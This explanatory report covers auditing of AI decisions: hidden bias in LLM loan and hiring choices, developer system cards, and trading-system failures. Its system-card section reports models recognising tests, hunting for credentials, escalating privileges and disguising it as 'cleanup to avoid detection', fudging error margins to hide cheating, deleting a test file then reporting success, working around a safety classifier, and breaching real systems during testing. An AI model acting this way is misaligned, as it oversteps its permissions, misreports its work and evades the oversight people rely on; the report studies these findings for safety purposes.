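Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether an auditor could find a language model's biases by reading the reasons it gives for decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. A language model read 30 inputs for each task and proposed characteristics that might matter, such as gender or the formality of the writing. The researchers' software produced two versions of each application that differed in one characteristic, and compared the decisions. They counted a bias as unmentioned if it had a statistically significant effect and the model making the decisions cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

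In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications with identical finances but different sentences about religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

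Most of the effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women without mentioning it, and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people. Two models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, a preference that an auditor using a standard list of protected groups would not have tested for. A third of the effects are uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals included zero. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic influence on decisions and leave it to users to judge whether it is unfair.

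The researchers measured the method's sensitivity by instructing one model to favour or reject certain applicants and to hide this in its reasoning. The method caught 34 of 40 secret biases (85%). This is better evidence than most bias tools have, but natural biases, like other natural faults, may be harder to find than planted ones. All the models in this test were biased, so the test didn't measure how often the method flags an unbiased one. The method can also find only the biases that the first language model generates.

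*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) had earlier reported the same omission in hiring decisions. Across 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, the model's reasoning never mentioned either as a factor. If biased and unbiased models both leave race out of their reasoning, an auditor can't use its absence to tell them apart.

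### How realistic context brought bias back

Karvonen and Marks also showed how a simple test can miss a bias. They gave language models résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender, along with instructions not to discriminate. In the simple version of the task, four open models had racial gaps in interview rates of no more than about 2 percentage points. They then added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and culture, and kept the same instructions. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Across all models and contexts, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

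The effects were hard to predict. Three commercial models developed racial gaps of 6–9 points when they read a description of Meta and answered only "yes" or "no". Asking for reasoning first removed the gaps, but they returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

An auditor who used only the simple test would have found no bias in these models. The discovery should also reduce confidence in that test when it finds no bias on other characteristics, such as age or disability. Karvonen and Marks go further and argue that less-studied biases probably persist too, since developers have prioritized race and gender biases and still not removed them. The inference is reasonable, but their experiment did not measure those less-studied biases.

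Interpretability was more useful for the repair. The researchers recorded the models' internal values on a separate set of artificial examples and found a direction that distinguished the two racial groups, and another for gender. For a list of internal values v, a direction u of length 1, and a midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along u, the edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is the current position along that direction. If the position is 5 and the midpoint is 2, the edit moves it to 2 and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. The researchers applied this at every layer and every token, for both race and gender.

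The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all. It also worked when the only sign of race was membership in a college's alumni network, although the artificial examples had not used colleges. This is good evidence that the directions captured something the models used in their decisions. The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

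The edit requires access to a model's internal values, so the researchers could not try it on the commercial models. They also tested only two racial groups and two genders, and they left out detailed job descriptions. A company that repaired its model this way would have strong evidence that the edit reduced bias in similar hiring tasks, but very little evidence about the model's other faults.

### Biased wording and preferred price patterns

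Two finance studies use "bias" for things that may not be unfair or harmful decisions. Tatsat and Shater, the Barclays analysts, searched a public catalogue of sparse autoencoder components for "gender bias awareness" and found components for gender differences, discrimination, and discussions of bias and privilege. For the loan bias detector described earlier, they chose components that were highly active on invented biased statements.

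The detector flagged all three biased sentences and passed both neutral ones, but five sentences written for a demonstration can't give a useful error rate. About a quarter of the components active on a plain sentence about income and debt were also classed as bias-related, which suggests that the bias-related group was very broad. The experiment did not measure any reduction in bias, although it appears under the heading "Bias Detection and Reduction".

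This detector might catch a loan officer's prejudiced note, but it would probably miss the loan decisions in Arcuschin and colleagues' example, where the model justified opposite answers with neutral language about debt. It could also flag a customer's complaint about discrimination, because some of the components respond to discussion of the subject. A flag should therefore hardly change the estimated chance of another fault until someone has compared actual decisions.

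Gerami and Duraiswami (2025), in *Auditing Algorithmic Bias in Transformer-Based Trading*, use "bias" for a preference for certain price patterns. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next hourly return of Nvidia's shares. Its inputs were the returns of Nvidia and four other chip companies, AMD, Micron, TSMC and Intel, over the previous 64 hours. To measure reliance on each stock, they calculated its excluded information:

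E = U − I

Here I is the information that one stock gives about the model's prediction, and U is the information that at least one of the stocks gives. A low E means that little information is missing from that stock alone, which the researchers interpret as high reliance.

Gerami and Duraiswami expected the model to rely less on a stock when its implied volatility was high, meaning that option prices pointed to large future price swings. But the correlation between excluded information and implied volatility was close to zero. The model relied most on AMD, which had the highest volatility of the four. They warn that bad news about AMD alone could wrongly lower the forecast for Nvidia.

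They then trained the model with the other companies' prices at three-hour and five-hour intervals instead of hourly ones. Excluded information fell and was lowest at five hours, so the model seemed biased toward slower price movements. This bias may be useful, because prices taken at longer intervals contain less random noise and, as the researchers note, may reduce overfitting. They did not measure profits or losses, so the study does not show that either pattern is a fault.

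The measure can also mislead because chip stocks often move together, so AMD's returns could carry information about the prediction even if the model ignored them. A trading firm should change AMD's recent returns, holding the other returns fixed, and measure how much the forecast shifts. A real but harmless preference would be no reason to suspect a careless process.

### Checks after a finding

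The first check is to confirm the bias by changing inputs. For the invoice agent, the company could create 2,000 pairs of invoices that differ only in whether the supplier is foreign. Suppose that the agent holds only the foreign invoice in 90 pairs and only the domestic one in 40. The difference is 50 in 2,000, or 2.5 percentage points. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also used, considers only the pairs with different decisions:

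(90 − 40)² / (90 + 40) ≈ 19.2

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the supplier's location made no difference, so this effect is very unlikely to be chance. Someone should also check that the pairs differ in nothing else. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to screen their variations for unintended differences, and this screening removed 42% of the proposed characteristics.

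Next, the company should measure harm in real outcomes. It could take invoices with the same risk score and compare how many foreign and domestic ones are fraudulent or wrong. If fraud is much rarer among the foreign invoices, the agent is too strict with those suppliers. The company should also count late fees and lost suppliers, since a small difference in decisions could be expensive or trivial. It needs to investigate a random sample of the invoices the agent didn't hold too, so that it doesn't learn only about the held ones.

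The right fix for a bias depends on its cause. In the health case, the algorithm was predicting the wrong target, so removing race again would have achieved nothing. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, instructions against discrimination did not work reliably, while the internal edit worked in every context they tried.

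The company should then retest on cases that nobody used to design the repair. These should include realistic supplier histories, email threads and company policies, because a repair that works on invoices alone may fail when the agent has more context. The repair has failed if the bias has disappeared only from the agent's written reasons. The retest should also cover ordinary performance, since the repair could make the agent worse at catching fraud.

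Finally, the company should search for related faults, which is the only step that directly addresses the 19% chance of another serious fault. It should start with anything that shares the bias's likely cause. If the agent learned from past payments that clerks had delayed, it may have learned other habits from the same clerks. The company should also check other tasks. In Arcuschin and colleagues' results, three of the seven models had an unmentioned gender bias in all three tasks, though preferences about language and tone did not carry over consistently.

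### Whether penalising disclosed biases discourages the search

If disclosing a bias makes a whole system look riskier, vendors may decide not to look for biases. In the earlier example, the trading bot qualifies for deployment if the chance of a fault is below about 17%. Without an audit the chance is 12.5%, so the bot already qualifies and an audit can only reduce the vendor's chance of deploying it. The audit has a 32% chance of finding a bias, which would raise the chance of a fault to 19% and block deployment.

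A missing audit is usually evidence about the vendor, though this argument treats it as neutral. Suppose that 90% of careful vendors audit for bias but only 40% of careless ones do. A system without an audit then has a 72% chance of coming from a careless vendor and a 23% chance of having a serious fault. If a vendor audits, finds a bias, discloses it and repairs it, the chance of another fault is about 14%. Only the audited system now passes, even though the estimate still counts the bias against it.

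These percentages are invented, and the result depends on careful vendors being considerably more likely to audit than careless ones. A buyer can avoid relying on that by requiring the same audit from every vendor and choosing the auditor. It can also choose not to fine a vendor or end its contract over a bias the vendor reported promptly. But it shouldn't lower its risk estimate as a reward for honesty, because the estimate determines whether someone still needs to check the payments.

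Buyers should also avoid penalising models for mentioning sensitive characteristics. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned them far more often than the other models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested. It mentioned one characteristic related to race in 67.5% of ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions decisions, it sometimes cited an applicant's background as a benefit to diversity, while in loan decisions it often called such details irrelevant. The researchers found no unmentioned biases in its admissions decisions, but they say the underlying biases still existed.

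Counting the biases Grok didn't mention would therefore make it look fairer than it was, and counting the ones it did mention could make it look worse than a model that hid the same preference. Either count would give developers a reason to change what the model writes without changing its decisions. Buyers can avoid both problems by changing the inputs and measuring how often the decision changes, whatever reasons the model gives.

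## Interpretability in the release records of language models

Developers usually release a language model with a system card, a long document describing how they tested the model and why they decided to release it. Anthropic first included interpretability findings in its September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its cards since then show how it used such findings in real release decisions, and later events show how much warning the findings gave.

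### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

The interpretability work in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 is mostly about evaluation awareness. The model often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, and it rarely misbehaved in those cases. It may therefore have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early stage of its assistant training with the final version. On tests of misbehaviour, features for fake or fictional content were among those whose activity had increased most. The researchers then used steering to suppress ten features that might support evaluation awareness, along with four directions they had found by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real. They got these results:

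| Test | Responses that mentioned a test | Harmful actions, normal model | Harmful actions, recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations such as deleting incriminating files (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Google DeepMind's quoted rate of about 8% comes from the most effective directions on the first test. Most of the others gave 1–5% or zero. The highest of the 14 results is also probably somewhat too high, because each comes from only 100 prompts. When the researchers suppressed ten random features with the same strength, the model took no harmful actions, which is evidence that the effect was not just due to disturbing the model. Even the highest rate was below the rate of about 11% that the previous model, Sonnet 4, showed without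 steering.

None of these rates estimates how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without writing anything about whether it should, which was unusual even for misbehaving models. Anthropic suggests that steering may have damaged its reasoning. The directions might also have encoded some of the model's general tendency to behave well, in which case suppressing them would cause misbehaviour even if the model had never recognised the test. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, because the prompts and features didn't refer to good or bad conduct, but couldn't rule it out.

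The researchers also used 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model to check whether four of the features predicted behaviour without steering. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features distinguished harmful from harmless ones only slightly better than chance, so a firm could not rely on these features to stop an agent's harmful actions.

Anthropic recommended that white-box audits become a standard part of testing before release. It also wrote that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not be enough, and that people need to observe it in realistic versions of the highest-stakes settings where it will work. These positions are compatible because the internal analysis had exposed a weakness in the tests that would take better tests to fix.

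Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment in later cards. For Claude Opus 4.5, it also used features to investigate cases in which the model had deceived people by omission. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) extended suppression to tests of deception, flattery and biology knowledge. The biology test is a useful addition because a model that recognises a test of dangerous knowledge could deliberately do badly on it.

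The technology site All Things How reports that Opus 4.7 mentioned evaluation in fewer than 1% of transcripts from its main behavioural audit. But suppressing the internal signs of evaluation awareness increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models. If the suppression worked as intended, the model was recognising tests without saying so, and an auditor who only counted mentions would have missed this.

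### What the release decisions rested on

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, a set of protections against misuse and theft of the model. In the system card's section on the release decision, Anthropic bases this choice on automated tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. That section does not mention the interpretability findings, although Anthropic says in general terms that the testing in the card informed the release.

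Capability tests became less useful as the models improved. Anthropic had set scores in advance below which it would rule out that a model could automate a junior researcher's job, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully do the job. Its alignment tests also found that Opus 4.6 was better at concealing sabotage and sometimes took risky actions without asking, but Anthropic judged neither problem serious enough to affect deployment.

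Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compare the new model with one that Anthropic had already assessed. The main stated grounds for these risk decisions were:

| Model | Date | Main stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Capability tests well below the next danger threshold |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Capability tests, expert judgement and the staff survey |
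| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Cyber capabilities, which led to a restricted release |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | No advance beyond Anthropic's most capable model |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | No more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, and no new concerning alignment properties |

Assessing a model by comparing it with an earlier one saves work, but it carries over any errors in the earlier assessment. Anthropic had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. If that assessment was too optimistic, the conclusion about Opus 5 probably is too.

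### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview contains the most detailed analysis of internals in these records. Some of the findings are alarming, but Anthropic attributes the model's restricted release largely to its cyber capabilities. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Anthropic offered it only to partners that maintain important software, for defensive work. It says its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction.

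The findings about the model's behaviour did affect the advice to those partners. Anthropic urged them not to deploy Mythos Preview where its reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse, and to be cautious about leaving it unmonitored where it could do significant harm. A company that let the model release payments without a clerk would go against this advice.

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date and as the one that probably poses the greatest alignment risk. Both can be true, because a more capable model can do more damage when it fails, and people trust it with more. Suppose a better model cuts the chance of a serious fault in the invoice agent from 10% to 5%, and the company then lets it handle payments ten times as large. If the loss from a fault rises from £4 million to £40 million, the expected loss rises from £400,000 to £2 million.

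Mythos Preview is also an example of a favourable review followed by serious problems. Before letting staff use the model widely as an agent, Anthropic held it back for 24 hours while its teams ran about a dozen sets of tests, including an audit with evaluation awareness suppressed. The teams found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, and internal use began on 24 February.

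The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards. Early versions of the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials that nobody had given them. One version published internal code on a public website against the user's wishes. Another, asked to stop one evaluation job, shut down similar jobs belonging to every user. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving versions it later replaced.

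Anthropic explains that the review did not test the model enough in long agentic sessions, that many of the worst behaviours were rare, and that the deadline encouraged people to look for blatant failures. Interpretability could not make up for these problems, because steering changes how a model responds to a scenario but someone still has to create the scenario.

Some of these behaviours were so rare that almost no review would catch them. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. Even a review of 100,000 similar sessions would have had less than a 10% chance of including a clear cover-up.

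A model could in theory evade testing by misbehaving so rarely that testers would be unlikely to notice. To test whether Mythos Preview could do this, Anthropic asked it to take a harmless action, such as using a certain variable name, 1% of the time. It should have done so about 40 times in 4,000 attempts, but without help it never did. When the prompt suggested a way to generate random choices, it did so 18 times. These results give some reassurance about deliberate evasion, but little about the incidents in internal use, which Anthropic attributes to reckless attempts to finish a task.

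### What the internals showed during cover-ups

Anthropic examined these incidents with several tools, including sparse autoencoders, steering and a newer one called an activation verbalizer. The verbalizer is an early version of Mythos Preview trained to describe internal activations in words, much like the activation oracles in AuditBench. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can invent details, but treats repeated references to the same concept as solid evidence that the concept is present.

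In one incident, the model needed to edit files it did not have permission to edit. It found a way to run code with extra privileges, and designed the code to disable itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model gave the innocent reason that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active as the model worked, and the verbalizer described the last step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". The internals added information here, since a person who read only the comment might have accepted it.

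In another incident, users had told the model not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the answer and deliberately widened the margin of error. It wrote in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so a person reading the reasoning could have recognised this part of the cover-up.

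The researchers already knew the model had misbehaved in both cases, so the findings don't show how often a "strategic manipulation" feature is active in harmless sessions.

The tools' results were also open to different interpretations. When a safety classifier blocked the model from putting a dangerous permission setting in a script, the model wrote that the block was right. It then planned a version with a place for the user to add the setting. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, while the verbalizer's output described the request as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the model represented its plan as a way around a check, but not as wrong. One of the tools may instead have given a wrong result.

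In steering experiments on the session where the model looked for credentials, the researchers found that it searched less whether they increased or decreased a feature for unsafe and risky code. Increasing the feature made the model refuse more often, while decreasing it led the model to go about the task in ordinary ways. A high reading could therefore come before either a harmful action or a refusal, which would make the feature difficult to use as an automatic alarm.

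Steering the model with emotion-related directions such as "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia made them less common. Anthropic found that the calmer directions reduced the time the model spent deliberating. A firm that treated signs of calm as signs of safety could therefore judge the model safer when it was more likely to act destructively.

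The tools were more clearly useful for monitoring training. The researchers sampled training transcripts and flagged those in which a chosen feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. A pipeline built on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting ones, and people read the most concerning ones. In one flagged transcript, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing was active as it did so. Training on that episode could have taught the model to ignore restrictions.

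Anthropic sometimes fixed problems found this way, but never trained the model directly to reduce the features' activity. This avoids the danger Shah and colleagues describe, that training against a monitor teaches a model to hide from it.

### Evaluation awareness in audits and in ordinary use

Anthropic used the verbalizer to estimate how often Mythos Preview recognised a test without mentioning it. The researchers removed audit scenarios that referred to testing, applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns, and graded the resulting descriptions for signs of evaluation awareness. They found clear signs in 7.6% of turns, and in most of these the model did not mention a test. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In 465 sessions of internal coding work, with about 2,700 turns, they found such signs in seven turns, or about 0.3%.

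The model showed signs of evaluation awareness at least 25 times as often in audits as in ordinary work. This ratio doesn't show how well the model can distinguish tests from real use, because the two sets of conversations also differed in subject. The audits included shutdown threats and discoveries of wrongdoing, while the ordinary sessions were about programming. Anthropic accepts that the model might mistake real high-stakes situations for tests more often than it mistakes real coding work for tests. A fairer comparison would use real and artificial cases of the same kind, such as suspicious invoices from a company's records and suspicious invoices that an auditor wrote.

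The 7.6% figure is an average, and unspoken signs of test awareness were especially common in high-stakes scenarios that gave the model a lot of autonomy, as an agent that can release payments would have. About 29% of the audit conversations contained at least some of these signs. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in how well the model behaved in those scenarios. It considers the rate low enough that, with its other evidence, it has a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour in unusual cases.

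That confidence depends partly on the verbalizer, which agreed only weakly with a second method. This second method was a probe, which the researchers built by comparing the model's internal values on prompts that described a situation as a test with those on similar prompts that did not. They found the probe noisy. Anthropic had more confidence in the result when both methods strongly flagged the same conversation. But nobody knows which method was right when they disagreed, so the true rate could be well above or below 7.6%.

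The tools also gave different results in another case. During training, the model deleted a test file that it had been told not to modify, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's output mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but the sparse autoencoder showed no grader feature. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer in this case and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. This is plausible, because autoencoders missed many rare features in the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues.

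Steering an early version of Mythos Preview to suppress its evaluation awareness moderately increased its misbehaviour. The largest increase was in cooperation with human misuse, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6. This suggests that the model's good behaviour in audits did not depend mainly on recognising that it was being audited, though the experiment could cover only the situations in the audits.

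### Three breaches during testing

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model) had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which the player must break into a practice system. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

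Anthropic found the breaches only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access (The Hacker News, 2026). It found three incidents, or about one in 47,000 runs. But Claude may have had no real target within reach in many of those runs, so the rate among the others could be much higher.

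The earliest breaches date from April, but nobody at Anthropic recognised them for about three months, and it released Opus 4.8 in May. Anthropic reports that none of the models copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape the test environment. It also reports that the models had their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that normally guard against misuse. The breaches are therefore poor evidence about how often the complete product would fail, but better evidence about the models themselves, which are also what interpretability findings describe.

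Findings available in April had already given good reason to worry about a capable model with an unexpected internet connection. During training, Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Anthropic had also written that its automated audits struggled to imitate long sessions on networked computers. But the finding about network restrictions came from automated summaries of what the model did in training, and required no analysis of its internals.

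In a later assessment, Anthropic says that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as that seen in the breaches. Anthropic found biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident but could not trace it to a single cause in training. It reports that such reasoning has become less common across its released models, and suggests that newer training environments are responsible. It has also added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured exercise that cannot be solved within the rules.

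The suppression experiments test whether a model behaves worse when it doesn't recognise a test, which is a different problem from the one in the breaches. In the breaches, Anthropic had given the models an exercise, but the systems they attacked were real. If a model mistakes a real system for part of an exercise, it is more dangerous because it believes it is being tested. Researchers could look for this by strengthening the internal signs of evaluation awareness in realistic scenarios and checking whether the model becomes more reckless.

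The invoice agent could make the same mistake. If it mistook an unusual payment request for a test, it might release the money because it assumed no real account was involved. An audit would miss this if it checked only how the agent behaved when it suspected a test, and not what it did with payments that looked real.

### Developers as judges of their own models

A developer has a commercial interest in releasing its model, and it usually also chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release it. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided which safeguards Opus 4.6 required. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

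Outsiders cannot repeat an internal analysis without access to the model's internals, which makes independent checking harder. Anthropic also relied on its own models for much of the analysis. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised the training transcripts of Mythos Preview, another Claude-based pipeline sorted the transcripts that features had flagged, and the verbalizer was a version of Mythos Preview. If these models share a blind spot, several checks could miss the same fault, as Olah had feared.

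Anthropic's system cards are more credible because they include findings that make its models and its own procedures look bad. Anthropic disclosed that its 24-hour review had missed the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview. It also admitted that its judgements of capability increasingly depend on subjective impressions, and that it had found oversights late in the process that could have led it to overestimate the reliability of monitoring a model's written reasoning. But a developer can report a weak audit honestly, and readers can't use these admissions to estimate how many problems Anthropic missed.

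Outsiders do take part in testing. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research tested Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and government organisations and the company Andon Labs were among those that tested Mythos Preview. Andon Labs found that early versions of Mythos Preview acted more aggressively than Opus 4.6 when told to pursue a single goal in a competitive setting. This finding usefully corrected the favourable average results, but it came from testing the model's behaviour, not from checking the features or the verbalizer's descriptions.

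An outside team with the same 24 hours and the same short scenarios would probably have missed the same failures. Outsiders would be most useful if they could choose their own scenarios, examine the model's internals themselves and show how they had scored in audits with planted faults.

OpenAI responded to its models' breach of Hugging Face mainly by strengthening its controls. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it tightened sandboxing (isolating a model from other systems), network access and permissions across its research systems. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning and began rewriting its safety rules. Controls had also worked on Mythos Preview. When the model tried to get around the block on its permission setting, the safety classifier caught that second attempt too, and the model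 then wrote a clean script.

Controls can fail as well. OpenAI's models got out of their sandbox through an unreported software flaw, and Anthropic's test environment was open because two organisations had misunderstood each other. A firm therefore has to test its controls on its own system, including when they are misconfigured. A system card can't replace these tests for the invoice agent, because the developer hasn't seen the company's payment permissions or supplier database.

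## Trading systems: controls, failures and the use of explanations

An explanation of a trading bot's model covers only one part of the software between market data and a completed trade. A typical system has five parts:

1. **Data:** the system collects prices, the state of the order book and perhaps news.
2. **Forecast:** a model turns the data into a prediction, such as the bot's "buy" score of 0.80.
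3. **Order decision:** a rule turns the prediction into an order, for example to buy £100,000 of shares whenever the score is above 0.75.
4. **Execution:** a program called an order router splits the order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges.
5. **Risk limits:** separate checks reject orders that are too large, or stop trading after a set loss.

Feature attribution on the "buy" score explains only the forecast. The analysts can't use it to check whether the inputs were up to date, whether 0.75 is a sensible threshold, or whether the router sent the order only once.

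### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost over $460 million because of a fault in its order router. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the fault began with an update for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once a customer's order was complete, and it never retested the function. In late July 2012 Knight installed the new code on the router's servers in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

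On 1 August the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders without counting how many shares it had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares and $3.15 billion of short positions.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. On average, Knight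 was adding about $2.5 million of unwanted positions every second, so a working automatic limit would have triggered almost at once.

Explaining a forecasting model would not have exposed this fault, because the router made no forecast. The customers' orders were genuine, and an analyst who examined the reasons for each one would have found nothing wrong. The SEC points to a much simpler control that Knight lacked, a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

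The case for letting the investment firm's bot trade without approval depended on a £1 million loss cap. Knight's $2 million limit shows that a firm can have a cap on record that has no effect. People were also watching Knight's system but could not identify the problem in time.

### Forecast errors and trading losses

Even when the fault is in the forecast, its effect on profits can be hard to predict. In *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems* (2021), Deza, Travers and colleagues built a trading system for eight randomly chosen companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Its neural network used past prices and 13 measures of tweets about each company, such as average positive sentiment, to predict a probability distribution for the day's return.

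A simple rule was to buy the shares at the open and sell them at the close whenever the predicted return was zero or higher. A more cautious rule was to trade only if the prediction was at least one standard deviation above the average return of recent days.

The researchers then looked for small changes to the tweet data that would distort the forecast. They used the model's gradients to find the input with the most influence and changed it by a small amount:

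x̂ = x + d × sign(∂θ/∂x) × ε

Here x is the input, θ is the part of the forecast they wanted to move, d is +1 or −1 for the direction, and ε is the size of the change. They repeated this many times and kept each input within its historical range, so that the altered data would still look ordinary. For two of the companies, changing the forecast's standard deviation, which measures its uncertainty, gave these results:

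| Company and forecast | Forecast error | Return, simple rule | Return, cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autodesk, unaltered | 0.0199 | −11.3% | 2.2% |
| Autodesk, less uncertain | 0.0205 | −11.8% | 10.3% |
| BorgWarner, unaltered | 0.0191 | 4.3% | 7.4% |
| BorgWarner, more uncertain | 0.0192 | 8.7% | 9.8% |
| BorgWarner, less uncertain | 0.0195 | −9.6% | 6.4% |

The forecasts became less accurate in all three altered cases, but returns rose in some and fell in others. The trading rule explains much of this. If the predicted return falls from 4% to 2%, the simple rule still buys, so the error doesn't affect the trade. If the prediction falls below zero, the rule skips the trade, which helps if the trade would have lost money.

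Another test raised the predicted returns for Charter Communications, a cable company. The simple rule then traded on 74.7% of days instead of 40.0%, and its average return per trade fell from 0.32% to 0.17%. Its total return over 100 days barely changed, from about 12.8% to 12.7%. The cautious rule's total rose from about 5.4% to 7.1%, even though its average trade earned much less. But if each trade cost a further 0.1%, the simple rule's total would be 8.8% before the change and 5.2% after it, because it made nearly twice as many trades after the change.

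The test period was short and the cautious rule rarely traded, so luck probably had a large effect on individual returns. The general point doesn't depend on the exact figures. If analysts find that the bot relies too heavily on order-book depth, they should run the distorted forecasts through the order rule, the router and the trading costs to see how the fault affects the firm's profits. Deza and colleagues' system ends at the trading decision, so their stress test could not have caught a fault like Knight's either.

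### The Barclays experiments on headlines and sentiment

Tatsat and Shater, the Barclays analysts, tried to predict short-term price movements from news headlines. They ran headlines with known price movements through Google's Gemma-2B model and recorded which sparse autoencoder components were active. From these components, they trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits, to predict whether each price went up or down. Components for financial terms predicted falls, while those for ticker symbols and market news predicted rises. The tree also used components for place names.

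The paper says the analysts evaluated the tree with an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught, but it doesn't give the score. It also reports no trading returns and no test on headlines the tree had not seen. The tree is easy to read, but it is unclear why a ticker symbol in a headline should make a price rise. The pattern may be an accident of the sample. Gemma's training data could also have included reports of the same price movements, which would make the predictions look better than they would be on new events.

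Their larger experiment used steering to improve sentiment ratings. People had sorted sentences into five categories, from very negative to very positive, by what they implied about a company's financial health. Gemma-2B rated the same sentences with and without steering that increased a component for credit risk. With steering, the number of "very positive" sentences it rated correctly rose from 654 to 953, and the number of neutral sentences it wrongly rated "somewhat positive" fell from 132 to 36.

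The paper reports improvements in all five categories, so steering didn't just make every answer more positive. This is better evidence than the single sentence described earlier, but the paper doesn't report testing the component and its strength on sentences other than those used to choose them. The analysts also made no trades with the ratings. Given Deza and colleagues' results, a firm shouldn't assume that better sentiment ratings would lead to better returns.

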